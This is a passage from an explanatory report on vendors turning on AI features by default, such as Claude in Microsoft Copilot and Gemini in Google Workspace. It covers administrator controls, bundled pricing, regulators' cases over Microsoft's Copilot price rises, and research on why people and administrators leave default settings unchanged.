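Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced on 5 November in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude's processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. The announcement still described Claude as disabled by default for these customers, with administrators free to enable it. Within days, Microsoft told customers that on 9 December 2026 it would switch Claude on for those that had made no choice.

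For a company in Lyon, Claude was off by default, apparently because using it sent data out of Europe, and it will be on by default once the data can stay there. An administrator there might still want to confirm that processing has moved by the 9th, since Lamanna promised the move only by the end of December.

The Leeds firm gets the new default, but its data is not processed in the new location. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, reports that Anthropic processes British customers' data in the United States. ChangePilot adds that Microsoft has not announced a commitment to process it in the UK. British customers are being offered much the same contract and place of processing as in January, when Microsoft chose to leave Claude off.

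GitHub kept customers' explicit choices when it changed its defaults, but Microsoft will override one kind. It is retiring the option that limits Claude to the Office apps. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), customers using this option will move to "All users" on 9 December unless they choose another setting. A firm may have deliberately chosen the option so that Claude could edit presentations but not work through everyone's email. It can switch to "Specific users and groups", but that setting doesn't limit what those users can use Claude for. Microsoft will keep "No users" settings and existing lists of people.

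Microsoft still leaves Anthropic's models with data retention, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off in every region until the customer explicitly opts in. For these models, the customer again deals with Anthropic as an independent processor, which stores the data itself, outside Microsoft's contract. Everywan reports that Anthropic keeps most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and content that its safety systems flag for up to two years.

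### Who could refuse, and how long they had

| Change | Announced | Took effect | Time to refuse | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot app, original plan | 12 September 2025 | Due in early December, after a delay | About 11 weeks | An account with permission in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center |
| Copilot app, resumed | 2 June 2026 | From 4 June, in stages | 2 days before the first stage | The same |
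| Claude in most countries | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 days | Global Administrator; AI Administrator according to Asböck |
| Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, in the EU, EFTA and UK | Setting added 3 April 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 31 days | AI Administrator |
| Models that OpenAI runs itself | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 days | AI Administrator or Global Administrator |
| Claude across Copilot, in the EU, EFTA and UK | By mid-November 2026 | 9 December 2026 | About four weeks | AI Administrator or Global Administrator |

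A Global Administrator controls the whole tenant, while an AI Administrator manages Copilot and related services. Microsoft's documentation at first required the Global Administrator role to change the main Claude setting. In January, Asböck (2026) wrote in *Reminder* that an AI Administrator could change it, and by July Everywan found both roles listed in the documentation.

A company can change a setting within 30 days, but that is little time for its lawyer to examine where the data goes and its managers to agree on what Claude is for. In most countries, the 30 days for Claude's introduction also included Christmas. The people who can refuse are usually in IT. At the Leeds firm, the partner responsible for client confidentiality probably has neither administrator role and never sees the Message Center, so she depends on an IT manager to recognise that a notice about AI models also concerns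 her clients' data.

Everywan advises companies to find out who holds these roles. If five people are Global Administrators and nobody has the job of managing AI, any of the five can turn Claude on without telling the others. Each may also assume that another has read the notice.

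## How AI entered the price and then gained wider access: Google Workspace and others

Microsoft removed the need to install Copilot's app or sign a contract for Claude, but a company that wanted Copilot's paid features in Microsoft 365 still had to buy licences. Buying gives an organisation another chance to decide, because somebody has to request the money and explain its purpose, and somebody else has to agree. Some organisations also carry out their reviews at this step, as the American government does in its memo on buying AI.

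*Bundling* means including a feature in the price of a product instead of selling it separately. Customers no longer buy the feature on its own, so any review that depended on that purchase no longer happens. In January 2025, Google bundled its Gemini AI into most business plans for Workspace, its suite of email, documents, calendar and video meetings. Over the next two years, it let Gemini search more of those customers' data and brought some Gemini features to customers whose plans had not included them.

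### Gemini becomes part of the price

Until then, a company that wanted Gemini in Workspace bought an add-on for each user. Dischler (2025), in *Google Workspace enables the future of AI-powered work for every business*, gave the example of a customer on the Business Standard plan who had been paying $32 per user per month with the add-on. The same customer would now pay $14, $2 more than the plan had cost without Gemini. The plan had therefore cost $12 and the add-on $20.

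Prices were higher on flexible plans, which don't require a yearly commitment. CRN's *Google Workspace Gemini AI Price Changes* lists these prices, and the table shows them beside Dischler's example.

| Plan, per user per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Starter, flexible | $7.20 | $8.40 | +17% |
| Business Standard, flexible | $14.40 | $16.80 | +17% |
| Business Plus, flexible | $21.60 | $26.40 | +22% |
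| Business Standard without Gemini (Dischler's example) | $12 | $14 | +17% |
| Business Standard with the Gemini add-on (Dischler's example) | $32 | $14 | −56% |

Suppose the surveying practice of 200 people was on Business Standard at $12. Under the old prices, Gemini for the whole firm would have cost another $48,000 a year, and a manager would have had to justify that to the partners. She might have started with a trial for 15 people, at $3,600 a year. Under the new prices, the firm pays $4,800 more a year, which is more than the trial would have cost, and everybody gets Gemini without anyone having to propose it.

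Customers also received the AI features before their prices rose. Google (2025) began rolling out the features to Business plans on 15 January, the day it announced the change, and to Enterprise plans from 29 January. Existing customers' prices rose on 17 March, or at their next renewal if they had a yearly plan that renewed later. Very small businesses did not face the increase until July. If a finance manager questioned the higher price in March, her colleagues would already have had the features for two months.

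Google listed more than 20 features in the bundle, including the meeting note-taker, email summaries, drafting tools, image generators and a panel beside each document where employees could ask Gemini questions. Most of them did nothing until an employee used them, so at this stage Google was mainly making AI available to staff rather than running it unasked. But a firm that wanted only meeting notes now got all the other features too. Google also stopped selling four separate add-ons, including one just for meetings and messaging that would have been closer to what such a firm wanted.

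There is a good case for bundling. Dischler argued that many businesses didn't know how to start with AI or struggled with its cost. A small firm that wanted Gemini could now have it for a tenth of the add-on's price. Dischler said more than 10 million businesses had used Workspace and more than 100,000 customers had taken up its generative AI in the past year. On those rounded figures, only about 1% had taken it up, although some of them may have been very large companies.

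At Business Standard prices, charging every user $2 more brings in as much as selling a $20 add-on to one user in ten. If fewer than one in ten were buying the add-on, bundling raised Google's revenue, though Google also had to pay to run the AI for everyone else.

A department head could have bought the add-on without any review, and a price increase can prompt a company to reconsider what it is paying for. But the company is then usually deciding whether to keep Workspace at all. Google announced no plan without Gemini at the old price, so the surveying firm could turn off AI features but could not save $4,800 by doing so.

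### The plan without Copilot

Microsoft bundled Copilot into its household plans at about the same time but, unlike Google, kept a cheaper version without the AI. Regulators in two countries are now examining whether it told customers about that version. Their cases don't cover business plans, but they raise the question of what a customer agrees to by letting a subscription renew, and organisations let software subscriptions renew too.

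The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary to the Federal Court in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans on 31 October 2024. It raised the yearly price of Personal from A$109 to A$159 and of Family from A$139 to A$179, starting with each subscriber's next renewal.

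Microsoft published a blog post about the change and sent two emails to the roughly 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. The ACCC alleges that these messages told subscribers they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also had "Classic" plans, which kept the old features and price without Copilot, but subscribers had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page to find them.

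In its *Concise Statement* (2025), filed with the court, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft falsely or misleadingly represented to subscribers that they had to accept the AI to keep their plan, that they had to pay more to keep it, and that their only other option was to cancel. The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to increase the use of Copilot, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of it.

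Microsoft apologised within weeks, saying "We fell short of our standards here" in a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *We're sorry*. It also emailed subscribers, offering to refund the price difference, back to their first renewal after 30 November 2024, if they moved to a Classic plan by 31 December 2025. Subscribers who didn't read this email stayed on the more expensive plan, as did those who hadn't read the earlier ones. The ACCC welcomed the offer but said it was not a settlement, and it still wanted penalties, according to the Australian law firm Maddocks (2025).

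In its defence, Microsoft admits that it didn't mention the Classic plans in the blog post or the emails. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026) sets out Microsoft's arguments. Microsoft says Classic was a "retention offer", a static product for people who were already leaving, and that companies normally make such offers during cancellation. It points out that the emails told subscribers how to manage their plans, and that it described the Classic plans in a blog post and a support article in January 2025. It also argues that its Australian subsidiary was only a reseller.

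Microsoft's broadest argument is that delivering new technology as it becomes available is "the essence of a subscription software model". If so, customers agree to later additions when they first subscribe, and a firm that subscribed in 2018 would have agreed to generative AI that nobody had yet built. The argument has some merit, because subscribers do expect improvements and few would want to approve each one. But Microsoft charged nearly 50% more for the Personal plan with Copilot, and it showed that it could supply the rest of the software without Copilot by keeping the Classic plans. Maddocks thinks the argument explains why Microsoft added Copilot but doesn't excuse leaving a cheaper option out of the emails, and expects the defence to struggle.

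Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of Microsoft's adjusted turnover over the period replaces the second figure.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) says the regulator has made no finding and plans to gather evidence until December. In Britain the Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026).

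Both regulators object to what Microsoft told customers, not to its bundling AI or making the bundle the default. If Microsoft had named the Classic plans in its emails, the ACCC would have little left to allege, but a subscriber who ignored those emails would still have renewed with Copilot at A$159. A company that sells only a version with AI, as Google did to its business customers, has no cheaper option to conceal.

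### From the open document to the whole account

Once Gemini was included in the price of Workspace, Google could extend it without selling anything more. On 22 April 2026, Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* announced a system that lets Gemini search a customer's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and files in Drive. Google said users would no longer have to supply the background to every request by hand.

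Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* gives the example of an employee who asks Gemini, in a document, to write a project update for her manager. Gemini draws on the related meeting notes, files and chats to write a draft with citations. At the surveying firm, a request for a progress report on a bridge inspection could bring in the site diary, the client's emails and a chat in which two surveyors complained about the client.

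Gemini can use only what the employee asking already has permission to see, and Google says it doesn't train generative models on that data. That limit matters, but permissions are often looser than anyone intended. A trainee may be able to open a spreadsheet of salaries that someone saved in a shared folder three years ago. She was unlikely to find it when she had to look for files herself, but is more likely to see it when Gemini searches for her.

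All four sources are on by default, and Google recommends keeping them all on. An administrator can turn each one off for the whole organisation or for particular groups. If Gmail is turned off as a source, users may lose AI answers in email search and an AI-sorted inbox. If Calendar is turned off, Gemini may be unable to schedule meetings from other Workspace programs.

What a firm loses by turning off a source can change. Google warns that a source that is optional for a feature today may later become essential to it, or the reverse. An administrator who turned off Gmail as a source in May because the firm would lose little might find by the following spring that several tools her colleagues rely on had stopped working properly, and she would have to make the same decision again with more at stake.

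Google has also widened Gemini's access in a way that leaves the choice with the user. *Gmail as a source in Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (Google, 2026) describes a workspace where people ask Gemini about a set of files. They could originally add only files and folders, but from June they could also add email threads. An employee has to pick each thread, so she knows that Gemini will read it. With Workspace Intelligence, she may have to check the citations to find out which emails Gemini used.

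### Gmail summaries for everyone else

The Gmail change of 10 November 2026 extended Gemini to more people. Business and Enterprise plans had included email summaries and the drafting tool "Help me write" since the bundling of January 2025. Google had left several plans out of that bundling, including those for schools, charities and frontline workers. It now offered thread summaries and a version of the drafting tool without personalisation to all Workspace users aged 18 or over (Google, 2026). A charity told by Google in 2025 that the AI bundle did not affect its plan could now have summaries at the top of its long email threads.

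Google told administrators in its notice that they could disable Gemini in Gmail, but only some can. Alamo found that Google's documentation lists this switch only for Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and a few education plans. On other plans, administrators can only set the default for "smart features", the wider setting that also controls the summaries, and employees can override that default.

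The features also depend on an earlier default, because they reach only people who have smart features turned on. According to Alamo, smart features are on by default everywhere except the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. A company that has never changed its settings therefore gets the summaries in its Toronto office but apparently not in its Dublin office, although Google described the new features as on by default in both places. European privacy law is probably part of the reason.

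### Who can turn it off

An organisation can carry out a decision against an AI feature only if someone there can turn it off, and for some features nobody can. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) reports that the exercise app Strava introduced AI comments on people's activities without letting them turn the comments off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and the researchers found a way to stop it for one video at a time but not for all.

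| Product | What an administrator can do | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace Intelligence, most plans | Turn off each source, for everyone or for chosen groups | Turn off Workspace smart features, which disables all Gemini features in Workspace |
| Workspace Intelligence, Essentials Starter and Individual plans | Nothing, because these plans have no admin console | Turn off Workspace smart features |
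| Gmail summaries and drafting, Enterprise Standard and Plus | Turn off Gemini in Gmail, for everyone or for chosen departments | Turn off smart features |
| Gmail summaries and drafting, most other plans | Set a default that users can override | Turn off smart features |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 Personal and Family | There is no administrator | Disable Copilot, or move to a Classic plan while Microsoft offers one |
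| Strava's AI comments, at their introduction | There is no administrator | Nothing |
| The price of Gemini in a Workspace plan | Nothing | Nothing |

When only users can effectively control a feature, the organisation can't enforce its decisions about it. Suppose the partners at the surveying firm agree that AI must not summarise correspondence about legal disputes. On Business Standard, their administrator can set smart features to off by default, but an employee who misses having mail sorted into tabs can turn them back on, which also brings back the summaries. Alamo advises firms in this position to decide inbox by inbox and then email everyone the rules, which is reasonable but depends on 200 people reading the email.

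The same administrator does have control over Workspace Intelligence. She can stop Gemini from searching the firm's mail for background to a report, but not from summarising a thread an employee has open, although both features process the same messages.

Google sometimes tells administrators that they have no control over a change. For a July feature that lets people use their phones to open a delegated mailbox (one they manage for a colleague), Google wrote, "There is no admin control for this specific mobile feature." The feature involved no AI, and administrators lost very little control because the phone app followed the permissions they had already set for the web. If Google said the same about an AI feature, administrators would need to check whether an older setting covers it.

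The surveyors' clients have no switch in the firm's account, and neither do some people inside an organisation. Google doesn't allow school pupils under 18 to use Workspace Intelligence, but if a pupil shares an essay with a teacher who has it, the system can draw on the essay when answering the teacher. Google says this applies to anything shared with an adult user, whether or not the person who shared it has access to the feature.

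### Hiding a feature and stopping its processing

Some switches only hide an AI feature, while others stop the software from passing data to an AI model. Hiding the feature is enough for someone who finds the summaries distracting, but not for a bookkeeper who doesn't want AI to process messages from the bank. She can't tell from the screen which kind of switch she has. Collapsing a summary hides it, but Gemini may already have processed the thread to write it.

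Many of the controls that Beignon and colleagues collected only hide or postpone a feature. In the note-taking program Notion, a new database came with an AI summary field. Users could delete any other field but could only "ignore" this one. Other apps offered "maybe later" where a user might have wanted to refuse for good.

The controls for Workspace Intelligence limit processing, but turning off a source doesn't block all access to it. Suppose an administrator turns off Drive as a source because the firm keeps confidential survey reports there. Gemini will no longer search Drive for material, but it will still read a particular report if an employee asks about it. It can also use a report that the employee has open while asking a question in the side panel. The setting doesn't apply to the Gemini app or to NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, which have their own controls. It can also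 take up to 48 hours to take effect.

This design is sensible because an employee who asks Gemini about a named file presumably wants it to read that file, while a search through everything he can open may turn up things he never thought of. The setting largely addresses the risk of accidental discovery, but it is not enough for a firm that has promised a client that no AI will process its documents. That firm would have to turn off Gemini itself, wherever its plan allows, and then do the same for the other Google products that can reach the files.

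The employee's own switch disables more, since turning off Workspace smart features removes all the Gemini features in Workspace for that account. But it applies only to their account, so if the bookkeeper turns it off and copies a colleague into a thread with the bank, Gemini can still summarise the thread in the colleague's inbox.

An organisation that wants to know what a switch does therefore has to ask the vendor whose accounts the switch covers, whether data still reaches the model when the feature is off and, if so, through which other products.

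### What a collection of interfaces can show

Beignon and colleagues studied how software companies use design to push people towards AI. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of recent AI-related changes in 53 programs and apps, including products from Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Meta. They drew on software they used themselves, social media, friends and colleagues, and calls for examples on the social network Mastodon. They included only features that the companies presented as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI.

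The three researchers grouped the examples by the strategy each seemed to use. They then compared the groups with an existing classification of deceptive design patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. They found two main strategies. In one, companies give AI features an advantage over the ordinary features around them, and the researchers divide it into four forms:

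- **Prominence.** Acrobat Reader showed the same AI assistant in two toolbars, the menu bar, a tooltip and a prompt, and again whenever someone selected text.
- **Privileged treatment.** Snapchat kept its AI assistant above a user's conversations with friends, even if the user had never written to it.
- **Interference.** In Notion, pressing the space bar could open the AI by accident, while other commands needed a slash.
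- **Defaults.** The Strava comments and Notion's summary field belong here. The researchers match them to a pattern called "bad defaults", meaning settings that are not in the user's interest.

The other strategy uses words and images. Companies mark AI with sparkles and purple gradients, as though it were magic, or present it as an assistant with a name. The researchers argue that both make users more forgiving of weak results, because a user who gets a poor answer is likely to think she phrased the request badly.

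The study is a useful catalogue, showing that on-by-default settings often come with other pressures, and that these appeared in many unrelated products within a few months. The researchers also suggest that companies push people to use AI partly to justify charging more, and cite Microsoft's price increases for its Personal and Family plans. Vendors that bundle AI have a clear reason to do this, since customers may resent paying for a feature they never use. But the researchers did not examine companies' internal decisions, and they say they do not claim that the designs are deliberately harmful.

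The collection also can't show how common such designs are. The researchers looked for AI features that stood out, so they were much less likely to find a program that added AI quietly and left it off by default. They acknowledge that the sample reflects the apps they use every day, mostly American ones, so they give no counts or percentages for their categories. Their judgement of which defaults are bad also rests partly on AI's environmental impact, the paper's main concern. A reader who gives that impact less weight might see Notion's summary field as a minor nuisance.

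For an organisation, the more serious gap is that the researchers didn't measure what users did. They think people may click on a prominent AI button out of curiosity or by mistake, which is plausible, but they didn't count clicks or follow anyone over time. They also had no group of similar users who saw the same product with the AI off by default, so it is impossible to say how much of the use comes from the default, how much from the sparkling buttons and how much from people who would have turned the AI on anyway.

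## Why people and administrators leave defaults alone

Beignon and colleagues could not measure how much a default matters. Researchers measure this by comparing two similar groups of people, one that has to turn an option on and another that has to turn it off. The *default effect* is the difference between the groups in how many people end up with the option. Psychologists and economists have measured it for pensions, organ donation, insurance and search engines, but hardly at all for AI features or for administrators choosing on behalf of an organisation.

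### Four reasons to do nothing

Suppose Google's notice about email summaries reaches the surveying firm and nobody there changes the setting. The administrator may have thought it too much effort to find the right page and work out what else the switch would turn off. She may have taken the default as advice, assuming Google knows what suits most firms. Researchers call this *endorsement*. Or she may have compared the alternatives with what the firm already had, so removing the summaries felt like a loss even though she would never have gone looking for them. Researchers call this *endowment*.

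An administrator may also leave a feature on because she never read the notice about it. A simpler switch would help someone who found the old one too much trouble, but not someone who doesn't know there is anything to switch off, so inattention needs a different remedy.

People who take a default as advice can be wrong about where it came from. An early version of Microsoft Word could save documents automatically, but the feature was off by default. In *Do users change their settings?*, Spool recalls interviewing users who had left it off because they assumed there was a reason. Several told him, "Microsoft must know what they are doing." Spool asked friends at Microsoft and learned that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes, which meant "off", expecting somebody to give him the real defaults later, but nobody did.

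Vendors choose their AI defaults deliberately, but they also profit when customers use the features. Customers who suspect a vendor's motives may resist its default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites one study in which sceptical consumers moved away from the settings a seller had chosen for them.

### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from experiments that directly compared opt-in with opt-out designs, with 73,675 participants in total. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This measure divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them, so that researchers can combine yes-or-no choices with amounts of money. In the 38 sets of results from yes-or-no choices, making an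 option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

The effects varied widely around the average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 cases, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Chance explained only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller ones on environmental decisions, but such differences left most of the variation unexplained.

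Jachimowicz and colleagues also tried to find out which causes mattered. Two trained coders read a description of each experiment and judged how far effort, endorsement and endowment were likely to have played a part. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or endowment, while effort made no detectable difference. However, the coders were guessing at what participants were thinking, and few of the experiments made opting out difficult. The paper contrasts this with Chile, where people who didn't want to be organ donors once only had to tick a box but later needed a notarised statement. Some AI features are also hard to refuse. For example, an employee who has to give up sorted mail to get rid of Gmail's summaries faces an obstacle that most of these experiments didn't include.

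The time people have to decide may explain some of the variation in how strongly defaults affect them. In four experiments on giving money to a charity or service organisation, White and colleagues found that the default had a marked effect on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones. In the first, 122 online workers earned an extra ten cents and could donate it to a children's cancer charity. Half had to click on a smiley face to donate, and the other half had to click on it to keep the money. Some later experiments gave people as little as two seconds to decide. Two earlier studies by other researchers had found that time made no difference, but even the quick decisions in those studies took about 20 seconds or more.

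A long notice period doesn't guarantee that an administrator will take time over the decision. Even with GitHub's 28 days' notice, an administrator who goes through a month of notices in one sitting may spend only a few seconds on each.

### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these averages. Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, which can make an effect look larger than it is. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications on *nudges*, which are ways of steering people's choices without forbidding any of them. Nudges include defaults, but also reminders, labels and the size of cafeteria portions. The average effect was 0.43.

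Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed Mertens and colleagues' data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for that bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues' reading of the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. In *Signal vs. Noise*, Stehlík (2025) described a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was also indistinguishable from zero after correction.

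The correction was less decisive for nudges that change the structure of a decision, a group that includes defaults. Their average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the plausible range ran from zero to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrections in both 2022 reanalyses, which assumed that the true effects of nudges spread evenly on either side of the average. In the data, 91% of the results were positive. If the true average is close to zero, many negative results must have gone unpublished. It is also possible that few negative results exist, because most nudges work slightly in the intended direction and some work very well. The data fit both explanations. Using a method that doesn't assume an even spread,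 Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 among positive results, within a wide range of 0.14 to 0.60. That estimate excludes nudges that backfired, so a vendor or regulator can't use it to predict the effect of a new nudge.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their data for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Their average effect size of 0.68 may well be too high, and the dispute is a good reason not to apply it to email summaries. Pension records are better evidence on defaults than the average effect of nudges, because they show what many thousands of employees did over several years.

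### Pension enrolment after the first year

Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a change from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in a 401(k), a retirement savings plan that many American employers offer. According to White and colleagues, 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. The finding helped persuade governments to support automatic enrolment, which US law now requires in most new plans.

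The gap in participation shrinks as people who were not automatically enrolled join on their own. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* follows employees over their first years in a job. In the second month, about 95% of those with automatic enrolment were in the plan, compared with about 55% of those hired before it began. By the twentieth month, participation among the earlier hires had risen to 80%, which cut the gap roughly in half.

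Automatic enrolment also adds less to retirement savings than early research suggested. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, gave an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. Tracking what happened to the money afterwards reduced the estimate to 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, and automatic increases on top of it added only 0.2%.

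Part of the reason is that employees without the automatic policies raised their own contributions over time. Others left their jobs before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew 42% of their account balances.

Many also refused the yearly increases. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly by counting only those who opted out before the first increase. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see what employees did on the day of an increase, only 43% accepted the first and 29% the third. A vendor that counts refusals of an AI feature only during the notice period could also overestimate acceptance, because some customers will object only when they see the feature working.

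People also opt out of a default when it costs them enough. Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a plan that took 12% of employees' income unless they chose otherwise. After a year, three quarters had opted out. Employees see a deduction of that size on every payslip, but the surveying firm gets no comparable reminder that an AI model has read its correspondence.

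Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in more than 100 American plans and a British survey. Automatic enrolment raised saving after 12 months, but much of the gain had gone by 36 months. His model reproduced the pattern when changing a contribution cost an employee about $250. Filling in a form doesn't cost that much, so the figure probably represents everything that makes people put off the change.

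If software customers behave the same way, most of those that want an AI feature will eventually turn it on, and a vendor that leaves it off by default will lose fewer users than the first few months suggest. Customers that don't want the feature may also eventually turn it off, but the AI will have processed their data until then.

### The search-engine experiment

Pension records show what people did but not why. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues designed an experiment that could separate the effort of changing a default from inattention. In March and April 2024, they recruited American adults who searched the web on a desktop or laptop computer. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months.

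The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. Almost all participants used Google at the start, and the few who used Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had separate groups.

| Group | People in the final analysis | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google users, control | 52 | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% of searches on Bing |
| Google users, active choice | 149 | Asked which search engine they wanted and guided them through the setting | 1.2% chose to switch to Bing |
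| Google users, default change | 136 | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 40% of searches on Bing after four weeks |
| Google users, switch bonus | 1,059 | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked for an active choice | 22% of searches on Bing by the end |
| Bing users, active choice | 32 | Asked which search engine they wanted | 14% chose to switch to Google |
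| Bing users, switch bonus | 33 | Offered $10 to use Google for two weeks, then asked for an active choice | 16% of searches on Google afterwards |

(The 22% covers people whose Bing results the researchers left alone. For some of the others they reversed the order of the results or removed the advertisements, neither of which had a statistically significant effect on how much people used Bing.)

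When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, almost all kept Google. In the default-change group, 81% accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and most of them did not switch back as soon as the two days ended. Among those who had switched, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Hardly any of these people would have chosen Bing at the start, and they could have switched back through a setting they had used only weeks before.

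At the end, the researchers asked people still using Bing why they had stayed. Some 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. The preference seems to have been real, because a third of those who switched for a bonus also chose to keep Bing when the researchers asked them again. They had learned that it was better than they expected, or had got used to it.

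To estimate inattention, Allcott and colleagues compared two groups who had both been able to try Bing, the default-change group and the switch-bonus group. Only the switch-bonus group later got a reminder and help with choosing. Bing kept a much larger share in the default-change group, so something was stopping people there from going back to Google. If effort had been the obstacle, some Google users in the active-choice group should have left when the researchers made it easy, but almost none did. Using a model, the researchers therefore estimated the cost of switching at less than a cent and attributed the gap to inattention. They estimated that 34% of users never consider the setting (confidence interval 20% to 41%).

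"Never" is an extrapolation from two months. The participants were paid survey-takers who were better educated than American adults in general, and the researchers note that they probably did not use employer-managed computers. Changing a search engine is also easier than finding the right page among Microsoft's admin centers. Some of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

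Requiring an active choice can have very different results depending on what people already want. In an experiment on organ donation by Johnson and Goldstein (2003), which White and colleagues describe, 82% agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The opt-in design kept many willing people from agreeing to donate. In the search experiment, the changed default left many people with an option they would have refused. Without an active-choice group, researchers can measure how much the results of two defaults differ, but they can't tell which default is closer to what people want.

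### A model of the gap

A simple calculation shows how inattention alone could affect the use of an AI feature. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same video service, and one administrator at each firm controls a new meeting summariser. A share *a* of the administrators never look at the setting. Of the rest, a share *p* want the summariser and make sure it is on, and the others make sure it is off.

- If the summariser is on by default, the share of firms using it is a + (1 − a)p.
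- If it is off by default, the share is (1 − a)p.
- The difference is a.

The default effect equals the share of administrators who never look at the setting (a), however popular the feature is among those who do look (p). Suppose a = 0.34, as in the search experiment, and p = 0.30. Then about 54% of firms use the summariser if it is on by default (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.30 = 0.538), and about 20% use it if it is off by default (0.66 × 0.30 = 0.198). The 34% comes from people choosing a search engine at home, and there seems to be no estimate for administrators. The 30% is only an illustration.

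The model also gives the number of firms that end up with the wrong result. If administrators who never look would have wanted the summariser as often as those who do, 102 of the 340 would have chosen it and 238 would have refused it.

| Design | Firms with the summariser | Have it but would have refused | Lack it but would have chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 538 | 238 | 0 |
| Off by default | 198 | 0 | 102 |
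| Active choice that everyone answers | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the summariser off by default produces fewer mistakes when fewer than half of firms want it. Inattention changes the number of mistakes but not which default produces fewer. If an unwanted summariser does three times as much harm as a missing one, off is the better default unless more than 75% of firms want it.

The model leaves out the other causes of default effects. Suppose the vendor's apparent recommendation persuades some administrators who do look, so that 40% of those who look want the summariser when it is on by default and 30% when it is off. The gap then grows from 34 to about 41 percentage points. The gap may narrow over time, as it did with pensions. Some firms that never chose the summariser may come to like it, as some people came to like Bing, so it would be wrong to count every unchosen deployment as a mistake.

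The calculation applies to features that run without anyone starting them. If the default only puts a button on the screen, someone still has to press it. Similarly, when health services book people in for a flu vaccination without asking, those who do nothing have an appointment but don't get vaccinated.

### The settings people do change

People may look at some settings far more often than others, in which case no single value of *a* will fit every setting. Studies of word processors suggest that they do. Spool asked Microsoft Word users to email him their settings file, and several hundred did. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. The exceptions were programmers and designers, who had often changed over 40% of them.

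Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996), in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, found nearly the opposite. They studied 101 people who used WordPerfect on their own computers and were not told that the study was about customisation. After 28 days, 92% had customised the program in some way, with an average of nine changes each. The two studies' results differ even for similar features. More than 95% of Spool's Word users had left automatic saving off, but 37% of the WordPerfect users had changed how often the program made backup copies, mostly to make them more frequent.

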